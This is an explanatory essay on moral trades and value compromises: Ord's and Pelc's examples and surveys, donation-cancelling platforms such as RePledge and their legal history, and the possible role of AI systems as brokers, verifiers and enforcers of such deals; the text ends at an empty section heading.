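# AI agents as brokers and enforcers of moral trades and value compromises

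## What are moral trades and value compromises?

A moral trade is a deal between people who disagree about right and wrong, in which at least one of them, and often both, thinks the deal makes the world morally better. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines it as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In a value compromise, a closely related idea, people with different values agree on one policy, institution or goal that gives some weight to each of their views. Both ideas come from philosophy and economics. People can make such deals without AI, but arranging them takes trust and effort, and some researchers now hope that AI systems could supply much of both.

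Ord's first example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering that the meat industry causes. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help the world's poorest people, eats meat because it is convenient, and does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Either can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 percent for that cause alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Paul would not have given up meat for the animals' sake, but he will do it to send several hundred dollars a year to the poor.

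Paul is merely indifferent to what Victoria cares about most, but Ord's other pair are opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and her coworker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000.

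The numbers in that example are neater than they would be in real life, where each side tends to think its own campaigners are better. Ord shows in a footnote that the deal can still work. Suppose Rebecca thinks that gun rights campaigners achieve twice as much per dollar as their opponents. Christopher's $1,000 then undoes only $500 of hers, so without a deal she thinks her side comes out $500 ahead. With a deal, Oxfam gets $2,000. She should accept if $2,000 to Oxfam is worth more to her than $500 to her lobby, or equivalently, if she values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to the lobby. Christopher can reason the same way about his own side, so both can accept even though they can't both be right about whose campaigners are better.

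The footnote's arithmetic can be extended. If Rebecca thinks her side is *k* times as effective as Christopher's, she should take the deal when a dollar to Oxfam is worth more than (1 − 1/*k*)/2 of a dollar to her lobby. That fraction is always less than one half, so even someone who thinks the other side's money is completely wasted should take the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good as a dollar to her own lobby. The planned donations don't have to be equal either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could redirect $1,000 each and leave $9,000 for gun control.

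Ord calls a moral trade *pure* when both parties think the result is morally better, and *mixed* otherwise. Both of these deals are pure, although Victoria and Paul each make a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would gain only money. Some deals that do good are not moral trades. Two charity directors might swap a car for a website redesign and both think the world better for it, but the swap is possible because their charities need different things.

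### Scoring a deal by two moral views

Ord draws this as a graph, plotting every option open to two people, acting separately or together. Each axis shows how good the options are by one person's moral view. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. The *default* is what would happen if the two made no deal. A *Pareto improvement* on the default is better on at least one view and worse on neither, and people who are free to walk away will not settle for less than the default. A person's *moral surplus* is how much better a deal is than the default on that person's view. Which deal they reach depends on how they bargain, and Ord warns that they may lose much of the possible surplus in bargaining.

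Sometimes no option beats the default for both. Ord imagines two people who spend a Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would get much more done together, but each thinks the other's project matters less, so much so that joining it would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. Call them Nadia and Tom, and give the options some made-up scores:

| Option | Nadia's view | Tom's view |
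|---|---|---|
| Work apart (the default) | 5 | 5 |
| Both work on Nadia's project | 9 | 4 |
| Both work on Tom's project | 4 | 9 |
| Flip a coin between the projects | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Both work on Tom's project, and Tom redirects a donation | 6 | 8 |

Neither joint project is acceptable as it stands, because each leaves somebody a point below the default. A coin flip is acceptable. It gives each of them an average of 9 and 4, and the coin need not even be fair: any chance between 20 and 80 percent of landing on Nadia's project beats working apart on both views. (If the same choice came up every week, they could just take turns.)

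The last row shows a side payment. Tom gets help with his project and in return moves some of his charitable giving to a charity that Nadia prefers, which takes away 1 point on his view and adds 2 on hers. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of picking Nadia's project would also give her 6 points, but it would leave Tom with 7, while the side payment leaves him with 8. Ord expects side payments to beat lotteries in most cases shaped like this one. Unlike the plain graph, both methods require that it make sense, within a moral view, to say *how much* better one outcome is than another. Neither requires comparing Nadia's points with Tom's.

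### A narrower definition

Ord's definition is broad enough to cover two people who hold the same moral theory, if that theory gives them different aims, as when each thinks that people should put their own family first. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, which also surveys Americans about such deals, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines the term more narrowly, counting a trade as moral only if each party cares how the other behaves. One test is whether the parties would rather be alike. Someone who prefers blueberries is lucky to have a neighbor who prefers raspberries, because they can swap, but a vegetarian would rather a meat-eating neighbor became vegetarian, even though they would then have nothing to trade.

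Pelc's test case is a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts. The Jewish colleague works over Christmas and the Christian colleague works on Shabbat, so each can keep a holy day. The swap has moral value for both, but Pelc counts it as ordinary trade because neither minds what the other does on those days and both benefit from their difference. Ord's wording seems to make it a moral trade, since the colleagues would have nothing to swap if their religious duties were the same.

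The choice of definition matters in practice. The Christian colleague can see at once whether the deal has given them Christmas off, but Victoria is bargaining for Paul's conduct, most of which she cannot see. Ord worries most about whether the other side will deliver and whether it would have done the same thing anyway, and these obstacles are most serious in the cases that Pelc's definition picks out. The broad definition is still usable as long as one remembers that those cases are harder.

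### Sharing one policy or one goal

In the trades so far, each party takes a separate action. Paul changes what he eats, and Victoria changes what she gives. Some disagreements can't be split into separate actions because there is only one thing to decide.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines a distant future in which deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across the board. The winner will use it to shape the whole future. Deep ecologists want to leave wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitat has to go. The camps are evenly matched, so if each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove 60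 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those that ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep the large animals and some of every species. Tomasik guesses that each side might value this guaranteed outcome at about 60. Both camps would live under a single plan designed to give each what it cares about most, rather than swapping one thing for another.

Some moral compromises rely on what *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) calls "hybrid goods", which serve two moral views with the same resources. The essay is from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could split the world between them, but both groups might do better with a single society whose members are blissful and wise. Hybrid goods are not always available. The essay mentions two people who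 care about worship but disagree about the deity, and no act of worship would satisfy both.

If parties cannot agree on what a joint AI system should do, they may prefer to get one each, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out. Specifying a goal for a shared system is harder than describing this default. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for two principals, the people on whose behalf it makes decisions. If the principals have the same factual beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent should maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, so they only have to negotiate the weights.

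Fixed weights on each party's utility are no longer enough if their beliefs differ. Critch and Russell imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no fixed set of weights can produce it. Critch and Russell prove more generally that the best joint policy shifts its weight over time toward whichever principal's beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

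The result matters for value compromises because people who disagree about values usually also disagree about many facts. Both sides may gladly sign a deal that later leaves one of them with very little. For example, once the cake turns out to be green, Alice would much rather have the even split.

A compromise also depends on how much weight each side starts with. Tomasik says each side's share will roughly match its chance of winning if the two fought, whether or not that seems fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) contrast two other methods. One adds up everyone's utilities and chooses the option with the largest total, which they describe as the most commonly accepted approach. The other is contractualist and looks for what all the parties would agree to.

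All of these methods assume that compromise is the right response to moral disagreement, which is disputable. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an all-purpose "AI Decider" whose decisions affect people with conflicting moral views. Emma and Fred, for example, disagree about whether they have a duty to give their vacation money to charity. A *moral solution* applies some moral theory or principle to the case and largely ignores who believes what. A *compromise solution* starts from the disagreement and looks for a fair or acceptable result, such as giving half. Robinson adds an *epistemic solution*, which treats Emma's and Fred's opinions as evidence about the moral truth. The Decider might then estimate a 50 percent chance that they have the duty and tell them to give the money to be safe.

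Value compromises are compromise solutions, and so are moral trades, since the deal depends on what the parties actually believe. Robinson argues that such solutions need a defense, because if there are moral facts, compromising with someone who is wrong about them may have a moral downside. Ord concedes that a moral trade that is better by the moral views of the people who make it could still be worse by everyone else's, or worse in fact. He thinks this is unlikely to happen on a large scale, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Readers who doubt that will want to be more careful about which deals they facilitate.

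### Can people of principle make such deals?

Ord argues that each of the main families of ethical theory leaves room for moral trade, though someone with firm moral views might think it wrong to bargain over them. Moral trade suits consequentialists well, because they judge acts by their results and mostly do not mind who brings a good result about. Deontologists think that some acts are required or forbidden whatever the results. They cannot agree to do something forbidden, but the deals above do not require this. They may still feel that a gift has no moral worth if the giver is only keeping a bargain. Ord replies that persuading the giver may have worth of its own, and that it would be puzzling if helping poor people did not make the situation morally better in any way.

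Virtue ethicists, who start from good character, seem the hardest to win over. Victoria may show compassion by refusing meat, but less obviously by talking Paul out of eating it. Ord replies with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, so a few years without meat might make Paul more compassionate. This is the weakest of the replies, since Paul would be practicing keeping bargains at least as much as compassion.

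Ord notes in a footnote that if nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, most consequentialists would have to conclude that it is *wrong* to keep their side of it. A deontologist with a rigid rule against breaking promises is a much safer partner. So although consequentialism fits moral trade best, consequentialists most need someone else to hold them to their deals.

AI systems could take on four jobs in such deals, and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a version of each. A *broker* finds partners and proposes or negotiates terms, for one principal or for both sides. Forethought imagines programs that search through people's wishes for promising matches, and AI delegates that bargain through a neutral mediator. A *verifier* checks whether the parties are keeping the terms, sometimes by examining private records that it cannot pass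 on to the other side. An *arbiter* decides disputed questions. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that people could one day trust an advanced AI to arbitrate which moral view is correct, and make deals that depend on the answer. An *enforcer* carries out the terms or the penalties even if a party has changed its mind, for example by paying out money that both sides deposited in advance. Victoria and Paul can do without all this because they are friends. If they were strangers, they would need a broker to discover that one cares about animals and the other about poverty, a verifier to check what Paul eats, and an enforcer with control over something Paul values.

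## Why are moral trades rare today?

Professional negotiators make moral trades fairly often. Ord points out that a senator with the deciding vote may back several government bills in return for one policy the senator cares about more. Pelc traces more than 140 debt-for-nature swaps back to a 1987 deal in which the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. The parties to such deals know who they are dealing with, have staff to settle the terms, and can usually see whether the other side has kept them. Private citizens have none of these advantages. Since 2000, several websites have tried to provide them, but most have closed or never opened.

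### Finding a partner and agreeing terms

Without a friend like Paul, Victoria would have to find a meat eater who wouldn't much mind stopping and who wants something she can easily provide. Pelc argues that political polarization makes such people harder to find. Americans increasingly live and talk among people who agree with them, and their views on religion, the environment and health increasingly match their party's. A vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can trade because neither has strong feelings about the other's cause. If diet and software both became party issues, they would lose that indifference and could no longer make the trade.

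Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* (2020) proposed a website that would collect donations meant for opposing candidates, send matching amounts from both sides to charity, and pass the remainder to whichever candidate had raised more. The next year, Neyman's *Status update* reported that the team, by then called Pact, had looked for users by buying campaign donors' email addresses and sending about 2,000 messages. Around 12 percent of recipients opened them, 1 or 2 percent clicked on the survey link, and five people, all Democrats, filled in the survey. Three said they would use the platform, but only one of them also wanted to hear when it could take donations. The team had calculated that it needed one such person in every 400. Cold emails get few responses whatever they offer, so this is weak evidence about what donors think of moral trade. It is better evidence of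 how hard it is to find participants when the broker knows almost nothing about the people it contacts, a difficulty that AI brokers might reduce.

Opponents like Rebecca and Christopher also need a third cause they both like. Pelc searched the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American opinion, for the causes least linked to political party, and chose public health, animal welfare and conservation. Neyman thought veterans' charities might attract Republicans without putting off Democrats, but a commenter had already ruled them out as political.

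Donors on opposing sides must also agree on an exchange rate. Ord suggests that each donor could name a rate, for example by offering to cancel each of their own dollars against 80 cents pledged to the other side, and that a website could match the offers as a stock exchange does. Both Ord and Neyman prefer to start with one-to-one matching, because donors then don't have to work out a rate. But this excludes every pair that would trade only at some other rate.

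### Will the other side deliver?

Ord uses the term *factual trust* for confidence that the other side does what it promised. Shoppers seldom have to think about it, because the greengrocer hands over the apples as they pay. But Paul has to keep his side of the bargain for years, and Victoria can't see most of what he does.

Pelc's model of a donation deal shows how much this matters. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to public parks. A player's score is

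*γ* × (own gift to own party) − *γ* × (opponent's gift to the other party) + *α* × (everything given to parks).

Here *γ* is the player's *intensity*, the value they place on a dollar given to their own party, and *α* is the value they place on a dollar given to the parks, which both players like. The table shows a player's score at two levels of intensity when *α* is 0.4.

| What the two players do | Score at intensity 1 | Score at intensity 2 |
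|---|---|---|
| Both give to their parties | 0 | 0 |
| Both redirect to parks | 80 | 80 |
| The player gives to the party, the opponent redirects | 140 | 240 |
| The player redirects, the opponent gives to the party | −60 | −160 |

If both players keep the deal, each gains 80 points. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, because a player at intensity 1 scores 60 points more by cheating, whatever the opponent does. Two players who look only at these scores will therefore both cheat and end up with nothing.

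Pelc predicts from the model that the deal will be less attractive to stronger partisans and more attractive when the opponent is more committed. Neither prediction follows from the equations in quite the way Pelc suggests. The gain from a kept deal is 200*α* at any intensity, because the party donations cancel out. Greater intensity raises the temptation to cheat, which is 100(*γ* − *α*), and raises the loss from being cheated by the same amount. A player at intensity 1 should risk the deal if the chance that the opponent will keep it is above 43 percent. At intensity 2, the chance has to be above 67 percent. Distrust therefore gives strong partisans a reason to hold back, which would disappear if both sides were sure that the deal would hold.

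Strong partisans have a second reason to refuse a deal if, like Rebecca in Ord's footnote, they think their own side gets twice as much out of a dollar. At intensity 1, such a player expects to come out 50 points ahead without a deal, so a deal worth 80 points adds only 30. At intensity 2, the player expects to come out 100 points ahead without a deal and should refuse the 80, even from a perfectly reliable opponent.

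As for the second prediction, the opponent's intensity is not part of a player's own score, so it can matter only indirectly, by making the opponent more likely to cheat. Pelc tested both predictions in a survey of 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans between November 1 and 4, 2024, the last days of the presidential campaign. The survey offered them a deal of this kind with someone from the other party, described as either moderate or strongly committed. Moderate partisans accepted 88 percent of the time and strong partisans 78 percent. The opponent's commitment made almost no difference, with 82 percent accepting a deal with a moderate and 83 percent with a strong partisan. Pelc suggests that two forces may have canceled out, since a committed opponent has more to give up but is also less pleasant to deal with. A simpler explanation, consistent with the equations, is that the opponent's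 commitment had no effect.

People can build some factual trust without AI. Ord mentions checking up on the other side, for instance by asking to see donation receipts at the end of the tax year, and calling off the deal after a breach. With Pelc's numbers, a player at intensity 1 who would be found out before the next round should keep the deal if the chance of another round is above 43 percent. Ord's other remedy is escrow, in which each side deposits money with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the deal. Escrow can work even if cheats are rarely caught, but the deposit may have to be very large. If one cheat in ten is caught and cheating is worth 60 points, the deposit has to be above $600 to protect a $100 trade (counting a lost dollar as one point). Few people would tie up that much money to help a park. Better checking would reduce the deposit needed, which is one reason to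 want AI verifiers.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Victoria also needs to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust*. It rarely comes up in shops. As Jeff Kaufman remarks in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), nobody buying milk worries that the store would have given it away.

Suppose, in Pelc's model, that the Republican's intensity is only 0.3. A dollar to the parks is then worth more to them than a dollar to their party, so they would give to the parks without any deal. A Democrat at intensity 1 gets 140 points without the deal and 80 with it. The Democrat loses 60 points by making the deal even though the Republican keeps every term, and someone who checked the payments would find nothing wrong.

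DuelGood, a nonprofit that cancels opposing donations and sends the money to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, ran into this problem when it asked for advice. One commenter on its post *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell* described a donor who favors gun rights but was going to support GiveWell's charities anyway. By giving through DuelGood, this donor can take $100 away from a gun control group without giving up anything. Another commenter added that such people have more reason to sign up than honest donors, who give up something for each match. If honest donors suspect this, they will leave, and the share of cheats will rise further.

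One partial fix is to collect the money in advance and forward it to the gun rights group if no match turns up, so that a donor who really prefers GiveWell runs a risk. The same commenter saw a way around this. A donor who plans to give $500 to GiveWell and $500 to gun rights can put the first $500 into DuelGood, see where it goes, and send the other $500 to the other cause. The donor still gives as planned, but a match also diverts $500 from the opposing side. Neyman considered sending only half of the matched money to charity in the discussion of his 2020 proposal. A $100 pledge would then move at most $100 to charity, no more than an ordinary gift, so people who care only about charity would gain nothing by posing as partisans. But honest pairs would also lose half the benefit.

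Ord thinks contract law is powerless here, because a court would have to decide what someone would have done without the trade. Long deals make checking up more effective but worsen this problem, because Paul may be fairly sure that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian this year, but he can't say the same about the next ten. Ord therefore recommends short deals between friends or people of known character. This severely limits the market, since friends tend to share values and so have less to trade.

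A busy market would also tempt people to behave worse so that others would pay them to stop. Ord's example is a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope of such a payment. Ord expects this to reduce the gains from moral trade but not to turn them into losses, since people would stop making offers that did more harm than good. That is too optimistic, because buyers would have to notice the harm, and they cannot tell who started eating meat for the money.

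### Vote swaps, RePledge and the law

The largest experiments in moral trade between strangers took place in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2000, a voter in a safe state might have preferred the Democrat Al Gore to the third-party candidate Ralph Nader, and Nader to the Republican George W. Bush, while a voter in a swing state preferred Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush. If each voted for their favorite, the vote for Gore would make no difference, because the result in that state was not in doubt. If they swapped, Gore would get a vote that might decide the election, and Nader would still get one toward the 5 percent share needed for federal funding in the next election. Thousands of people posted offers and found matches on sites such as Nader Trader and VotePair, according to Ord.

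The ballot is secret, so these voters had to take each other's word. It probably helped that both preferred Gore to Bush. Counterfactual trust, meaning trust that the other person would not have voted the same way without the swap, was harder to establish. Many swing-state supporters of a third party probably consider switching to a major candidate anyway, and a Gore voter who swapped with someone who would have switched regardless gave up a vote for nothing.

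The law stopped more vote swapping than mistrust did. Several vote-swapping sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit did not settle the matter until 2007, three years after the 2004 election. It held in *Porter v. Bowen* that honest vote swapping is, in the words Ord quotes, "at the heart of the liberty safeguarded by the First Amendment", provided that no money changes hands.

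Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at UCLA, and two colleagues started RePledge, a platform for canceling opposing political donations. Zolt pitched it as "Match.com for political opposites" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, describes how it would work in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). During a drive of one or two weeks, members would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. They could not back out once a payment company had put a hold on their cards. Suppose ten members pledged $100 each to one candidate and twenty members pledged $20 each to the opponent. The second group's $400 would cancel $400 of the first group's $1,000. All of the second group's money would go to charity, along with $40 from each pledge in the first group, and the first candidate would receive the remaining $600.

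This solves most of the problem of factual trust, because nobody has to rely on anyone else's promise. But it doesn't stop a member from sending the candidate another $100 the next day.

Ord writes that the FEC tied 3–3 on the project and that the site came down before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc writes that the FEC eventually approved the platform but that it never ran because it lacked funds. The FEC's own documents show that Ord and Pelc are describing different decisions.

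An FEC advisory opinion needs four votes. On May 10, 2012, the six commissioners split 3–3 on one draft and then 3–3 the other way on a second, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2012). A week later, the FEC's *Advisory opinion request 2012-08* (2012) announced that the case had ended without an opinion. The two sides had similar positions. The first draft, *Draft AO 2012-08 (Repledge)* by the Commission's lawyers Herman, Deeley and colleagues (2012), would have let the platform go ahead. Under the rival draft, *AO 2012-08 (Repledge) (Draft C)* by Herman, Deeley and colleagues (2012), a pledge was also not yet a campaign contribution, and money diverted to charity would not count against a donor's legal limit. One difference was that the rival draft treated the card processor's fees as contributions to the campaigns.

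Zolt asked again in August 2015. The FEC's *Certification* (2015) for October 29 shows that two more drafts failed, by 1–5 and 3–3. Eleven days later Commissioner Ann Ravel joined the three supporters, and a second FEC *Certification* (2015) records approval by 4–2. Ord's article, published in October 2015, was right about the tie but appeared before the approval. Pelc is right about the approval, but it came three years after the election for which Zolt first wanted it and covered only the two major-party nominees of 2016.

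The FEC papers don't explain why RePledge failed to run in 2016, when it had permission. Pelc cites the founder's estimate that it would have cost $2 million in 2012, mostly to set up card payments. Zolt and his co-founder Jonathan DiBenedetto told Neyman in 2020 that the law had been a bigger obstacle than the technology. They said the parties would probably sue a company that was taking their money, and the FEC's ruling was open to more than one reading. Zolt put the cost of something like RePledge at about $250,000. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but the explanations are compatible, since a platform likely to be sued needs money for lawyers. RePledge planned to charge a 1 percent fee, so it would have needed $25 million in pledges to recover the lower sum and $200 million to recover the higher one.

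Pact shut down without ever facing a lawsuit. In *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a 2025 discussion of another such platform, one of Pact's founders wrote that it failed mostly because it was "no one's first priority", and that about once a year someone gets in touch with the same plan. Apparently, few of the people drawn to the idea are willing to make it their job.

### Distaste for bargaining over principles

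Dislike of the idea probably doesn't explain why moral trades are rare, since most respondents in two surveys accepted a hypothetical one. In the first 2024 survey, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and met Taylor, who was about to give $100 to the opposite one. A friend then suggested that both give to a charity instead. 86.2 percent accepted when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 percent accepted when they were pro-choice and pro-life. Pelc designed the second survey to make the deal less appealing by excluding independents and replacing the charity that respondents had chosen with parks, and 83 percent still accepted.

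The first survey also asked for people's main reason to think twice:

| Main concern about the deal | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep it | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organizations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

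Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. That is clear for party donations, but the comparison is much closer for abortion, where the two moral objections together, at 29 percent, are more common than distrust of Taylor.

All of this money was imaginary, so nobody gave up $100 and nobody could cheat or be cheated. The survey also supplied a partner and a complete set of terms. The figures suggest that most Americans have no deep objection to moral trade, but they are a poor guide to how many would use a platform. Some of the finer results are also shaky, and the paper is still an early draft, which Pelc presented in January 2025. The introduction describes consequentialists as significantly more open to these deals and conservatives as significantly less. In the first survey, however, the link with consequentialism is weak (significant only at the 10 percent level) and political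 ideology makes no difference. The second shows no link with consequentialism, though atheists are clearly more willing.

One result suggests that people can have a distaste for moral trade that surfaces only when something prompts it. Before the question about Taylor, some respondents read a short explanation of vote trading in Congress, where members agree to support each other's bills. The rest read about how a bill becomes law. The text on vote trading made people significantly less willing to accept the deal, although Pelc had expected it to make moral trade look normal. Perhaps they disapprove of such deals among politicians and came to see their own the same way.

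Pelc also connects the result to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) on *taboo trade-offs*, in which people are asked to exchange something they hold sacred for something ordinary, such as money. Participants in that research reaffirmed their sacred values more strongly when those values were threatened. In Pelc's survey, the drop appears among people who tend to judge acts by duty but not among those who tend to judge them by results. However, the second group was small, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of the same size.

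Rebecca and Christopher give up one moral cause for another, so their deal is not a taboo trade-off in the strict sense. Paying a stranger to stop eating meat comes closer to being one. Ord suggests that a special currency that could buy only moral services might make people less anxious about mixing the sacred with the ordinary, though it would be much less useful than dollars.

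## How much could be gained if moral trades became cheap and reliable?

The easiest gains to count are in the money that opponents spend against each other. Ord estimates that donations to each pair of opposed causes, such as the pro-life and pro-choice movements, run from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars a year. Pelc reports that the two main US parties raised $2.75 billion for the 2024 election. If donors had given all of it to charity instead, charities would have gained about $8 for every American. In practice donors could redirect much less, because the two sides rarely raise equal sums and, as Tomasik points out, opposed organizations often do more than fight each other. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides services and also lobbies.

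Ordinary trade has achieved far more. Without it, Ord writes, people might do little more than survive, and he doubts that moral trade could match it. One reason is the difficulty of counterfactual trust, which better verifiers might reduce. The other would remain even in a perfect market: ordinary trade may already have secured the main benefits of exchange. Someone who cares about malaria doesn't need a partner with different moral views, because they can pay a charity's staff to fight it. (Ord says that one could see even this as a mixed moral trade.)

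Trades over conduct could matter more than trades over donations that cancel each other out. Many people buy meat from badly treated animals and get little out of it, and Ord argues that those who find this terrible could always offer them something in exchange. It is hard to say how much such trades would add, because Ord sees no clear way to sum gains across moral views. If the world were 10 percent better with moral trade by every view's standards, that would partly answer the question. But if the percentages differed, nobody would know how to weight them, and such numbers are incompatible with many moral theories.

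Forethought suggests measuring the gains in resources instead, by asking how much more each party would have needed to do equally well without the trade. In Pelc's donation model, each donor values a dollar to the parks as much as 40 cents to their own party. If a deal over $200 of donations is kept, it is worth as much to each donor as an extra $80 for their party, so the two donors gain $160 in total. These figures can be added up, but they give a rich donor's gains more weight than a poor donor's. They also measure how much people get for their money, which is not the same as how much the world improves.

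### When a compromise beats a gamble

Value compromises could have much higher stakes. In Tomasik's race between evenly matched deep ecologists and animal welfarists, each side expects 50 points from racing and perhaps 60 from a compromise. The 60 is a guess, which an appendix to the essay replaces with a formula. If the welfarists get *W* points, the most that the ecologists can get is

*E* = 100 − *W*²/100.

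If the ecologists start with total victory, they lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, because the welfarists can begin with the insects that ecologists hardly miss. The ecologists lose 19 points when the welfarists gain their last 10. Both sides therefore do better with a deal in the middle than with a race that each has an even chance of winning outright. For example, if the welfarists get 60 points, the ecologists can get 64. Any deal on the curve that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71 points is better for both sides than the race.

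The gain also depends on the odds. If the welfarists would win with probability *p*, the race is worth 100*p* to them and 100(1 − *p*) to the ecologists. By the formula, a deal that gives the welfarists exactly 100*p* leaves the ecologists with 100 − 100*p*², which is 100*p*(1 − *p*) more than they expect from the race. That is 25 points at even odds, 16 if the welfarists have a 20 percent chance, less than 1 if they have a 1 percent chance, and zero once either side has won, because the winner has nothing to gain from a deal.

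The two sides can also share the gain. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. When the welfarists have a 20 percent chance, Tomasik finds that this rule gives them about 34 points instead of 20, and the ecologists about 88 instead of 80.

These numbers all depend on the shape of the curve, which Tomasik chose for illustration. The curve bends because each camp cares about some things much more than others. The next table shows what can happen with other values when someone has to choose between a guaranteed half of the future's resources and a 50 percent chance of all of them. Having all of them is worth 100.

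| How value grows with resources | A sure half | An even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| More and more slowly (as the square root) | 71 | 50 |
| In proportion (linearly) | 50 | 50 |
| Faster and faster (as the square) | 25 | 50 |

People in the bottom row should refuse to compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain twice the size is worth four times as much, though he expects such views to be rare. People in the middle row are indifferent, unless fighting over the prize would destroy some of it. If the race destroyed a tenth, the gamble would be worth only 45 to them and they should settle.

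People whose values are linear in resources can also gain by trading with someone more cautious, much as an insurance company gains from its customers. A person in the top row should prefer a guaranteed share of anything over a quarter of the resources to an even chance of getting all of them. That leaves up to three-quarters for a linear opponent, who would otherwise expect half on average.

### Who gains a lot, and who gains little

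Compromise works best when people want different resources. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they wanted. Differences in how soon people want resources or how much risk they will accept can also make compromise easier. If people want the same resources, they may still find a hybrid good that serves both views.

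The prospects are much worse for people with linear views who want to do different things with the same resources. A second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, so they would always want a larger share. Forethought thinks such views may become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy all their other desires.

Having similar outlooks doesn't increase the gains from a moral trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because a shrine can stand in a protected forest.

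Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that even a perfect hybrid good would only double what two parties get if their values are linear in resources, because each could have used half the resources for its own ends anyway. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that 100 different moral views all rate as nearly ideal.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a far future in which most people care little about distant galaxies, so the few whose views are linear can get them by giving up little in return. If *B* of these few hold the correct moral view and *R* hold incompatible ones, the world achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. That is half if there is one rival for every person who holds the correct view, and 1 percent if there are 99. MacAskill considers trade and compromise the most likely route to a near-best future. But partly because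 of linear views and threats, he guesses that the future's expected value is only 5 to 10 percent of the best achievable, assuming that humanity survives.

People with linear views can do much better if they also share a weaker preference. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy, which they can fill with copies of themselves or with happy civilizations. They all value the civilizations, but only a thousandth as much as copies of themselves. If everyone chooses the civilizations, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of civilizations, which they value a thousand times as much as what they gave up. In general, *N* people who value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private one all gain by switching when *Nm* is greater than 1.

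But each of them would do better still if the other 999,999 switched and they did not. This is Pelc's prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Forethought's researchers first hoped that advanced AI would let people solve it with voluntary contracts, but they found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it. Governments deal with free-riders by taxing them, but a tax is not a trade because nobody can decline it. The largest gains may therefore require more than cheap and reliable deals.

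The calculation also assumes that people will spend more on shared goods when each dollar achieves more. Forethought notes that people today rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If they treat shared goods the same way, coordination won't make them spend more.

### Polarization and the room for trade

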